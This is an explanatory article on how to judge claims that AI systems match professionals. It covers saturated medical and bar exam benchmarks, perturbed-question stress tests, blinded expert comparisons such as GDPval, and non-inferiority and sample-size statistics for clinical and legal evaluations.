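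AI systems first reached passing scores on medical licensing questions early in the language-model boom. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* reports that Google's Med-PaLM exceeded the pass mark on USMLE-style questions. GPT-4 did the same in 2023, according to research by Nori and others cited in *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics*. By 2025, DeepSeek R1 answered 93% of a sample of 100 MedQA questions correctly, according to *Medical reasoning in LLMs*. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models from that year scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam.

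Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave all 1,273 MedQA test questions to 28 model configurations in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. Their figures, from October 2026, are the most recent.

| Model | Correct out of 1,273 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,233 | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,232 | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, free to download | 1,215 | 95.4% |
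| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,211 | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,067 | 83.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, reasoning off | 997 | 78.3% |

The top two models on MedQA differ by one question, and the leader's confidence interval runs from 95.8% to 97.7%. The test is saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A low score can still identify a weak model, but a company that advertises 97% on MedQA in late 2026 is claiming very little that its competitors can't also claim.

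Freyer and colleagues didn't measure how many of the questions the models had seen in training. The questions have circulated freely for years, so it's safest to assume that the models have seen many of them. New questions are the obvious remedy. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a test whose questions researchers can regenerate, so that a leaked set loses its value. A buyer can also ask for separate scores on questions published before and after the model's training data ends. If the model does much worse on the later questions and human candidates don't, a likely reason is that the model saw the earlier ones in training.

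### Whether the score survives a change to the questions

Nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data, but anyone can change a question and see how the model's answer changes. The instructions around a question can also affect the score. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with almost no instructions, it got 70.9% right. With worked examples and a detailed prompt, it got 79.5%. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers. A claim should therefore include the prompt that produced the score, and a buyer should ask whether the product's users will use a similar one.

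A stronger test changes the answer options. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question, the replaced option was "Reassurance". A model that had worked out that the patient needed only reassurance should reject the remaining options, while one that had learned to associate that kind of patient with that word would have no familiar option to choose.

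A clinician then checked every altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. The researchers gave six models both versions of those 68 questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning each time.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 18 |
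| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 26 |

(The article's running text attaches three of these losses to the wrong models, but the counts in its table are consistent.)

The altered version requires a candidate to reject every remaining option, while the original lets them pick the one that fits best without being sure about the others. The clinical reasoning therefore isn't quite the same in both versions, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it is, and that a fall in accuracy suggests pattern matching. A human would probably lose points on the altered version too. The researchers tested no humans, so the size of the fall doesn't show how far the models are from doctors.

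DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered 63 of the original questions correctly, but on the altered ones they got 57 and 40 respectively. The extra difficulty was the same for both models, so it doesn't easily explain the 17-question gap. A buyer who saw only the original scores would have thought them equally good.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, were the two models built to reason at length before answering. Most leading models now do this, but the newest test of this kind suggests that the problem remained in early 2026. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, altered questions from three medical sets and gave them to 17 models, including GPT-5.2 Chat. The hardest set came from clinical cases in the medical journal *JAMA*. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer on these cases, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis about half the time. When the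 replacement was "I don't know", it chose that option only about 25% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the 17 models' results on these cases by an average of just 2.4 percentage points.

Some of those errors may have been defensible answers. Bedi and colleagues discarded 32 of their 100 altered questions after a clinician checked them. Guo and colleagues worked at a much larger scale and say they didn't examine how close the wrong options were to the right one. The question in a *JAMA* case is what the doctor should do next, and the second-best option may be reasonable. Still, the wording of the replacement mattered a lot, which is a bad sign in a system that patients might ask for advice. Neither study covers the flagship models of late 2026. Those models may well lose fewer points, but a vendor who makes an exam claim today should be able to show the result of such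 a test.

### A stress test with missing and misleading images

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tried a wider range of changes, using medical quiz questions that combine a short case with an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. Clinicians picked out 175 questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. The table gives GPT-5's results, including those on a separate set of 40 questions in which the researchers swapped the image for one that made a different option correct.

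| Change | Before | After | What a sound test-taker would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | Fall to about 20%, or decline to answer |
| Shuffle the options, with the image | 66.3% | 70.9% | Stay about the same |
| Shuffle the options, without the image | 37.7% | 32.0% | Stay about the same |
| Replace all wrong options with irrelevant ones, with the image | 66.3% | 90.9% | Improve |
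| Replace all wrong options with irrelevant ones, without the image | 37.7% | 20.0% | Stay at about 20% |
| Swap the image so that another option is correct | 83.3% | 51.7% | Stay about the same |

Without the images, GPT-5 did almost twice as well as guessing. Replacing the wrong options as well reduced its accuracy to chance, which suggests that the original set of options, perhaps remembered from training, had revealed the answer. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer and the scoring counted refusals as failures. A careful doctor would also refuse to diagnose a rash without seeing it.

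The result with swapped images is the most worrying for a clinic, because a system that keeps giving the expected answer when the scan shows something else could harm patients. Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new images may have been harder to read. They also found that newer models did better than older ones under these stricter conditions, so the rise in exam scores reflects some real improvement.

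*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may keep the same answer when a question is changed because it has failed to register the change. A good retest therefore needs some changes that should leave the answer alone, such as a new order of options, and some that should alter it, such as a different scan or a new allergy in the patient's history.

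### What a pass certifies in a human

Even with fair marking, an accurate percentile and new questions, a model's pass on a licensing exam is weaker evidence of professional ability than a person's, because the exam was designed as only one part of certification. Katz and colleagues note that a typical bar candidate has at least seven years of higher education, including law school. Many states also require a separate ethics exam. Doctors spend years treating patients under supervision before practicing alone. The written exam checks one part of this preparation, and licensing authorities rely on the rest to cover what the exam does not test.

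An example with invented figures shows how much of our confidence in a new lawyer comes from law school rather than the bar exam. Out of 1,000 law graduates, 800 pass the exam. Of those, 720 can interview a client and get the important facts, as can 100 of the 200 who fail. Before anyone sees a result, the chance that a graduate can do this is therefore 82%. Learning that the graduate passed raises it to 90%, so the exam adds eight percentage points and most of the confidence comes from law school. A model that passes hasn't been to law school, so the 82% doesn't apply to it, and the exam includes no client interviews that could be used to estimate a new figure.

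The exam does predict other skills in people to some extent, because the same years of study and practice tend to produce them together. Someone who can explain the rules of evidence has usually also written memos, taken criticism from a supervisor and learned when to ask for help. A language model acquires its abilities differently and can have some of these skills without the others. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored at the 86th percentile of July takers on multiple choice but at the 48th on written work, which is closer to lawyers' daily work. OpenAI also reported that it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on Advanced Placement English Literature.

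A system can also have a good average but be weak in one subject. GPT-4 answered 88% of the contracts questions correctly but only 65% of those on torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), where the average student got 71%. Strong results in other subjects made up for this in the total, so a firm that handles injury claims would want to see the torts score too.

A high exam score still rules out one important kind of incompetence. A system that didn't know the material couldn't answer 97% of new questions across the whole of medicine. Even on Bedi's altered questions, the best two models got about 80% right, when guessing would have scored roughly 25%. In the Japanese study, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 93% of the hardest questions correctly. The study tested whether such models could serve as knowledge sources for medical education. An exam is a sensible test for that purpose, although students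 would also need to know how often the explanations are wrong.

The reply is strongest when an exam is used to reject systems. In the October 2026 comparison, Kev 4B scored 67.7% and Liquid d1 scored 88.4%. Both are small models built to choose among fixed options, and they cost about the same per question. A clinic that needs medical knowledge from such a model can rule out Kev 4B without testing it on patients.

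## Judge a blinded comparison by experts

Most professional work, unlike an exam, has no answer key. Two lawyers can draft quite different contracts that are both good, and other lawyers are the obvious people to choose between them. In a blinded comparison, these judges don't know which work is the AI's. The usual result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which they prefer the AI's work.

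### Setting up the comparison

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a large blinded comparison by experts, and its steps show where such a comparison can start to favor one side. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector they chose the occupations done mainly on computers that have the highest total earnings, usually five per sector. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and private detectives.

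Professionals in each occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product. They had at least four years' experience, with an average of 14, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Other experts reviewed each task, five times on average. One task, shown on a *GDPval* poster from 2026, asks a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii to write an illustrated manual for handling reservations. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The published scores come from an open set of 220, five per occupation, so a GDPval result for lawyers is based on five legal tasks.

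The human work in GDPval sets a high standard for comparison. Experienced professionals chose familiar tasks and did them properly, taking nearly seven hours per task on average.

Next, the researchers removed the models' names from the file names. They gave other professionals in the same occupation the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders had to justify their choices in writing. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

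Judges should see the work in random order, because they may be stricter with whatever they read first, as doctors were in the Nigerian study described below.

### How ties change the score

Suppose judges compare a system's work with a professional's 100 times, and the system wins 40 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 50. Its score depends on how the researchers treat the ties.

| How a tie counts | Calculation | Score |
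|---|---|---|
| As nothing | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| As half a win | (40 + 5) / 100 | 45% |
| As a win | (40 + 10) / 100 | 50% |

If ties count as wins, a company could claim parity even though the professional won ten more comparisons than the system. The same rule would give the professional a score of 60%. Only counting each tie as half a win always gives 50% to two competitors who win equally often.

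GDPval's headline figures count a tie as a win. In the first results, graded by human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, so the professionals won the other 52.4% outright. Patwardhan and colleagues' claim that the best models are approaching the experts' quality is fair, but their claim that models matched or beat the experts "in just over half the tasks" doesn't follow from 47.6%. According to the research group Epoch AI, the public leaderboard has both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties figure, so two people can correctly quote different scores for the same model.

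Scores have risen quickly since then. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives GPT-5.2 a win rate of 70.9% against professionals in December 2025. The *GDPval* poster reports roughly 74% for the top model, counting ties, with experts as the judges. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed these scores, again counting ties:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
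| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The tie rule doesn't explain the rise from 47.6% to 84.9%, since both figures count ties as wins. But OpenAI's table doesn't identify the graders, so anyone who cites 84.9% as the judgment of professionals should first check whether professionals did the grading.

GDPval has become less prominent since then. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses other benchmarks in its tables of professional work. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a score of 1,890. That score ranks models against each other and doesn't measure how often any of them would beat a professional. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GDPval tasks on GPT-6 Astra in September, the model needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Turn counts help estimate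 costs but don't measure quality. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed GDPval-AA as an additional evaluation, outside the company's main index.

### When judges can guess, or care about looks

A file can still reveal who wrote it after the names are removed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok sometimes mentioned itself by name. They left these signs in because editing them out would have changed the work the experts were judging.

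Blinding matters because people rate work differently when they think they know who wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated versions of a legal document acknowledging a debt. They consistently rated documents labeled as human work as more correct than those labeled as AI work. They also generally preferred the longer version, so a wordy system could score higher even with perfect blinding.

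In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), examiners in Thailand blindly marked bar exam essays by eight AI models, which researchers had hidden among those of 42 human candidates. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the humans 12.0. But the average is a poor guide to most of the models, because five of the eight scored no higher than the median human. The best human scored higher than all eight.

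Formatting can sway judges even when they don't know who did the work. GPT-5 produced black squares in more than half of its PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a prompt that told it to check its layouts. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with these errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told the model to check that its work was correct, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

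Appearance matters when a client has ordered slides, but a claim about accuracy needs a separate accuracy rating. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The graders liked Claude's layouts, while GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions. A firm that cares mostly about correct figures could pick the wrong model if it relied on the overall ranking. Occupations also differ in the types of file they produce, so the gaps between file types may partly reflect the kind of work.

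### How much the judges agree

If two experts often disagree about which piece of work is better, one expert's preference is weak evidence. GDPval's human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. That sounds reasonable until you consider how often they would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

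If ties are rare and neither side is the favorite, two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Kappa is then (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.42, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Random disagreement usually makes a difference look smaller than it is. Suppose each judge picks the better piece of work 82% of the time, so that two judges agree about 71% of the time. A system whose work was better on 90% of tasks would then win only about 76% of comparisons, and one whose work was better on 10% would still win 24%. A shared bias is more dangerous because it can make the result look more reliable than it should. If every judge likes long answers, for example, they will agree with each other more.

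Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the agreement among humans. If we again assume 50% agreement by chance, though, the humans were 21 points above chance and the automated grader was 16 points above. The researchers still recommend human graders and don't consider the automated one a full substitute.

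An automated judge may also work well on human writing but fail on AI writing, which is what a buyer needs it to grade. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, checks whether an AI judge can replace a human reviewer, with 0.5 as the pass mark. With one expert's marks as the reference, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on human solutions and 0.00 on AI solutions. Its average mark across both kinds of solution was almost identical to that of blind human reviewers, so a vendor who published only the average would have hidden the problem.

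### What the win rate leaves out

In a win rate, a slightly dull memo and a dangerous one count as the same loss, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but the human's was better | about 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic if someone used it | about 3% |
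| Better than the human's after all | 23% |

"Catastrophic" covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so the 3% of its losses rated catastrophic come to just under 2% of all its work, or about one task in 55. That one failure could easily matter more to a hospital than the other 54 tasks. The experts rated only the model's losing work for severity, so nobody knows how often the professionals made equally bad mistakes, or how many serious errors well-presented winning work contained.

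A high win rate doesn't translate directly into time saved either. The researchers estimated the average time per task if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work whenever it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, that gives about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes, or six hours, compared with about 6.7 hours without AI. GPT-5 alone is 90 times faster than a professional, but a professional who uses it this way is only 1.12 times faster than one working without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have finished later than without AI. The estimate leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that gets through review, but it may also understate the time saved, because people learn to write better prompts.

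All these results apply to work that someone has already defined clearly. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, on confidential personal data or on knowledge that nobody has written down. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and did worse the longer a task took. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these prompts because it struggled to work out the missing details.

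### Law professors judge each other's answers

GDPval compares long pieces of work, while *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compares short answers to questions that students might ask after a class on contract law. The researchers invited all 60 US professors who had recently taught from the same casebook, and 16 took part. The researchers picked 40 of the professors' questions, ten of each of four types: the content of a case or statute, legal doctrine, hypothetical cases and policy.

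Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40, as did Google's NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers and couldn't declare a tie, and each answer appeared on the left or right at random. Forcing a choice avoids the argument about how to count ties, but it counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

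| | Win rate in human–AI pairs | Judges' rate of flagging answers as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.92% | 3.41% |
| NotebookLM | 74.75% | 3.64% |
| Professors, average | 24.67% | 12.06% |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 2.96% to 51.15% | 1.00% to 39.75% |

Together, the two systems won 75.33% of the time. Every judge preferred the AI answers overall, including the most skeptical, who chose them 56% of the time. The best professor was about as good as the two systems.

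In this study, an answer counted as harmful if a judge flagged it as harming student learning. The flags show that the AI didn't win by giving smooth answers that experts considered misleading. However, flagging was optional, and the judges gave their opinions without necessarily checking the law. Professors also varied widely around their average, and judges flagged at least one professor's answers less often than either system's.

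To limit the effect of style, Salinas and colleagues made the formatting uniform and told the models to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if a question needed it. They also measured features such as length, readability, structure and tone of confidence, and calculated how often the AI should win on these alone. It won more often than that, so the measured features don't explain the whole preference.

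It's hard to rule out the effect of style completely, though. The word limits came from sample answers the professors had submitted with their questions, not from the answers that were compared with the AI's. Longer answers won significantly more often, so some of the AI's advantage could still come from length. An answer can also sound more polished in ways the researchers didn't measure.

The human answers were probably not the professors' best work either. Salinas and colleagues asked them to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Those limits are realistic for a quick question after class, but they make the answers a poor basis for claiming that AI knows contract law better than professors do.

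The researchers also checked whether the judges shared a standard. Pairs of judges who saw the same two answers agreed about 65% of the time on hypotheticals and doctrine, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Salinas and colleagues note that these rates are well above the lowest agreement possible given the AI's win rate. A stricter baseline is the agreement expected by chance. Judges who each picked Gemini at random 76% of the time would agree on 0.76² + 0.24², or about 63%, of comparisons. The evidence for a shared standard is therefore good on policy questions and rather thin on hypotheticals and doctrine.

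Professors did the judging in August 2025. To add newer models, the researchers used another AI, Llama-4 Maverick, as a judge after finding that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every model above the average professor. The comparison with humans is more convincing than the order of the top models, because AI judges are known to favor long answers and models from their own family.

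The headline of Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* is much broader than the result. The professors judged answers, and the study didn't measure whether students learned from them. In the same announcement, Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says the researchers aren't advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors and that how to improve learning with them is still an open question.

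### When the judges have met the patient

All the judges so far worked only from documents. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who had also met the patient would reach the same verdict. The study ran at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025.

A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. This produced two plans for every patient, one without AI help and one with it. A physician at the clinic then independently examined and treated the patient, so neither the plans nor the AI's comments affected care. The physician rated both plans, usually that evening or the next day, without being told which was which.

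The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%, and after 95% of visits they said the AI had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw much less improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, so there was plenty to fix, but the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the AI-assisted plans, with a confidence interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. Missing medicines fell by 2.5 points and missing care instructions by 2.2, but the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

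Three academic doctors then reviewed records for 59 of the patients, with two doctors assigned to each patient. They read the physician's note and all the test results before rating the health worker's two plans blind. The table shows how AI help changed the ratings given by each group of judges for these 59 patients.

| | Academic doctors who read the records | Physicians who examined the patients |
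|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | 15.8 points fewer | 3.6 points fewer |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | 12.5 points fewer | 5.0 points fewer |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | 8.4 points fewer | 6.5 points fewer |
| Chosen as the less harmful plan | 25.4 points more often | 7.1 points less often |

The changes in the academic doctors' ratings were all statistically significant, but none of the changes in the physicians' ratings were. A study that used only the record reviews would have reported a clear success.

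The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. With only 59 patients, the confidence intervals for errors overlap. The academic doctors' interval runs from about 24 to 7 points fewer errors, and the physicians' from 13 points fewer to 6 points more. The researchers also picked unusual cases, in which a physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans. The physicians' ratings of the much larger group are better evidence that the AI helped little overall.

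Until February 25, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first. Physicians judged the first plan more harshly, so including those visits would have made the AI look better. Abaluck and colleagues excluded them from the analysis of ratings, which reduced the sample from 660 visits to 491. Physicians could also guess which plan was AI-assisted somewhat better than chance, and they rated a plan more favorably when they thought it was AI-assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. The lawyers who rated the debt document had the opposite bias, so researchers can't assume which side a failure of blinding will help.

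Laboratory tests provided evidence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, then checked which tests the health workers would have ordered under their plans.

| Condition | Change in tests ordered after AI feedback | Positive results among the changed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 removed | 1 |
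| Urinary tract infection | 15 added | 1 |
| Anemia | 27 added | 1 |

Removing 30 unnecessary malaria tests was an improvement. A health worker mistakenly dropped the one malaria test that was positive, even though the AI had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment. Of the 42 tests the AI prompted health workers to add, 40 came back negative, but the urine tests could still be worthwhile because they cost about 50 cents each. The AI didn't significantly change how often patients with one of the three conditions would have got the wrong treatment.

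The most obvious explanation for the disagreement is that a written record leaves things out. A health worker may not notice a symptom, or may decide that it isn't worth writing down. A reviewer can check whether the plan fits the note, but a plan that fits an incomplete note can still be wrong for the patient. The language model's advice can be wrong for the same reason, since it is based on the same note.

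Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this explanation by replacing the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and asking the model for feedback again. Its suggestions about lab tests moved somewhat closer to the physician's decisions. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so missing facts in the note explain only some of the weak results.

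The advice was also mixed. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones.

A third explanation is that the two groups of doctors valued different things. Much of the gap came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to address it, and the academic doctors thought this would help patients a lot. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk. The physicians who had met the patients may have thought the blood pressure had little to do with the reason for the visit, or that the patients wouldn't keep taking the drugs.

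The on-site physicians were also an imperfect standard, since their own plans missed most of the cases of anemia and urinary tract infection that the extra tests found. But they had information that no reviewer could get from the file, and a developer can collect at least some ratings from people with such information. For a legal tool, the equivalent judge is the lawyer who interviewed the client and remembers him mentioning a second contract that isn't in the notes.

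## Work out how many cases the claim needs

A study that finds "no significant difference" between an AI system and professionals may only have been too small to detect one. Studies often report this result, and readers tend to conclude from it that the system and the professionals are equally good.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support* tested nine language models and three groups of physicians on questions about diagnosis and treatment. Attending physicians averaged 2.81 points. The best model, ChatGPT-4o mini, averaged 3.00 and the worst, ChatGLM, averaged 2.35, yet neither differed significantly from any group of physicians. The lack of a significant difference is therefore not enough to show that a model is as good as an attending physician.

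An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, and it can provide evidence against that assumption but never for it (Halsey, 2025, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*). Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that if a second non-significant result counts as confirming the first, researchers can virtually always get one by keeping the sample small.

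Suppose a system fails on 4 of 20 cases and doctors fail on 2 of 20. A press release could truthfully say that the difference isn't statistically significant, but a simple 95% confidence interval runs from 12 percentage points better than the doctors to 32 points worse.

### Turn "as good as" into something a study can fail

A non-inferiority margin, like the 5 points in the medication example, fixes this by requiring the company to prove its claim. If d is the system's failure rate minus the professionals' and Δ is the margin, the system passes only when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for d is below Δ. A system whose true shortfall equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. The table shows four invented results with a margin of 0.5 percentage points.

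| 95% interval for the change in failure rate | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points lower to 0.3 higher | No | Yes |
| 1.5 points lower to 1.9 higher | No | Not shown |
| 0.1 to 0.4 points higher | Yes, the system is worse | Yes |
| 0.7 to 1.5 points higher | Yes, the system is worse | No |

The first two results would both be reported as "no significant difference", but only the first supports a claim. The third is correct, though it looks odd, because a very large study can show both that a system is slightly worse and that the shortfall is within the agreed limit.

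A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows the method at full scale. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women whose mammograms were randomly allocated to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are missed by screening and found before the next round or within two years. The protocol allowed at most a 20% increase in these cancers with AI support.

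The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The system passed because the top of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20. The result supports the claim that AI-supported reading misses at most 20% more of these cancers. It doesn't show that AI support misses fewer, even though the observed rate was lower. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the result also doesn't show how well AI reads scans alone.

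Careless research makes non-inferiority easier to show. If follow-up calls miss half the complications in both groups, the difference between the groups will look smaller than it is. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials, warns that such flaws raise the chance of wrongly concluding that a treatment is non-inferior. In a trial meant to show that a treatment is better, the same flaws would usually make success less likely.

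### Who should set the margin, and when

A vendor shouldn't set the margin alone, because a wide margin makes success easier. In a hospital, clinicians and patient representatives who don't work for the vendor should set the margin and publish it before the first patient enrolls. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages later changes, since it's hard to convince anyone that the results didn't prompt them. It also wants a clinical reason for the margin, meaning an argument about how much loss patients could accept.

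Two of its other rules would be awkward for AI companies. If no feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters, researchers should admit this rather than pick an "arbitrary achievable margin". They also cannot justify a wider margin by expecting the product to have other advantages, such as convenience. An AI system may well be cheaper and faster than a doctor, and a hospital may reasonably accept slightly worse results in return, but it should decide after seeing measurements of both the advantages and the loss in performance.

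Lawyers have no equivalent guideline, and a single margin wouldn't suit all their work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the acceptable rate of invented citations differs between an exploratory memo and a brief filed in court. The partner who signs the brief should therefore set the limit for it, ideally with the client. A firm also has to measure errors directly, because reviewers who accept most of a tool's drafts may just be lenient.

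Researchers should fix the scoring scale in advance too. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested whether a language model could predict a complication of bleeding around the brain as well as two intensive care specialists could. In the planned analysis, the model was non-inferior in all three phases of the illness. When the researchers grouped its probabilities into the four categories the doctors had used, it no longer met the test for non-inferiority in the first phase. A study that doesn't claim parity doesn't need a margin. Prem and colleagues say that their 90-question comparison with physicians is descriptive and too small for a definitive conclusion either way.

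### No serious errors in n cases

A clean record is the easiest result to overrate. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious errors | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
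| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an AI system made no serious errors in 100 patients, the size of a study of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 in 100. After 250 cases without a serious error, the number in Utah's review stage for AI prescription renewals, the rate could still be about 1 in 84. At that rate, a clinic network with 10,000 visits a month could have roughly 120 serious errors a month. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, or about 3,700 under the stricter 2.5% standard used in non-inferiority trials.

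One serious error raises the requirement from 3,000 cases to about 4,700. Researchers should plan for this before testing, because a company that keeps adding cases until the figure looks good will pass more often than it should.

The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, 100 apparently clean cases are compatible with a serious error rate as high as about 6%. The cases must also resemble those the system will handle later. For example, a hundred straightforward renewals of the same blood pressure drug are little evidence of how well the system would handle a patient with failing kidneys.

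### A small rise in a failure rate

Most professional work already has some failures, so the claim has to be that AI doesn't add many. Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients under ordinary care, and the margin is an increase of 0.5 percentage points. The number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

The 1.96 sets a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is worse than ordinary care by the full margin Δ. The 0.84 gives a system equal to ordinary care an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. With p = 0.02 and Δ = 0.005, the trial needs about 12,300 patients per arm.

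That figure treats every patient as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, since a careful clinician is careful with all of them. The correlation within clinicians, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. If each clinician sees m patients, the study needs more patients by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

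With 91 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.9.

| Margin | Patients per arm, independent | Patients per arm, 91 per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,100 | 5,800 |
| 0.5 points | 12,300 | 23,400 |
| 0.25 points | 49,200 | 93,500 |

So the study needs about 23,000 patients per arm, from about 260 clinicians. Recruiting more clinicians with fewer patients each would reduce the number of patients needed. With 20 patients per clinician, about 14,600 patients per arm would be enough, but they would have to come from more than 700 clinicians.

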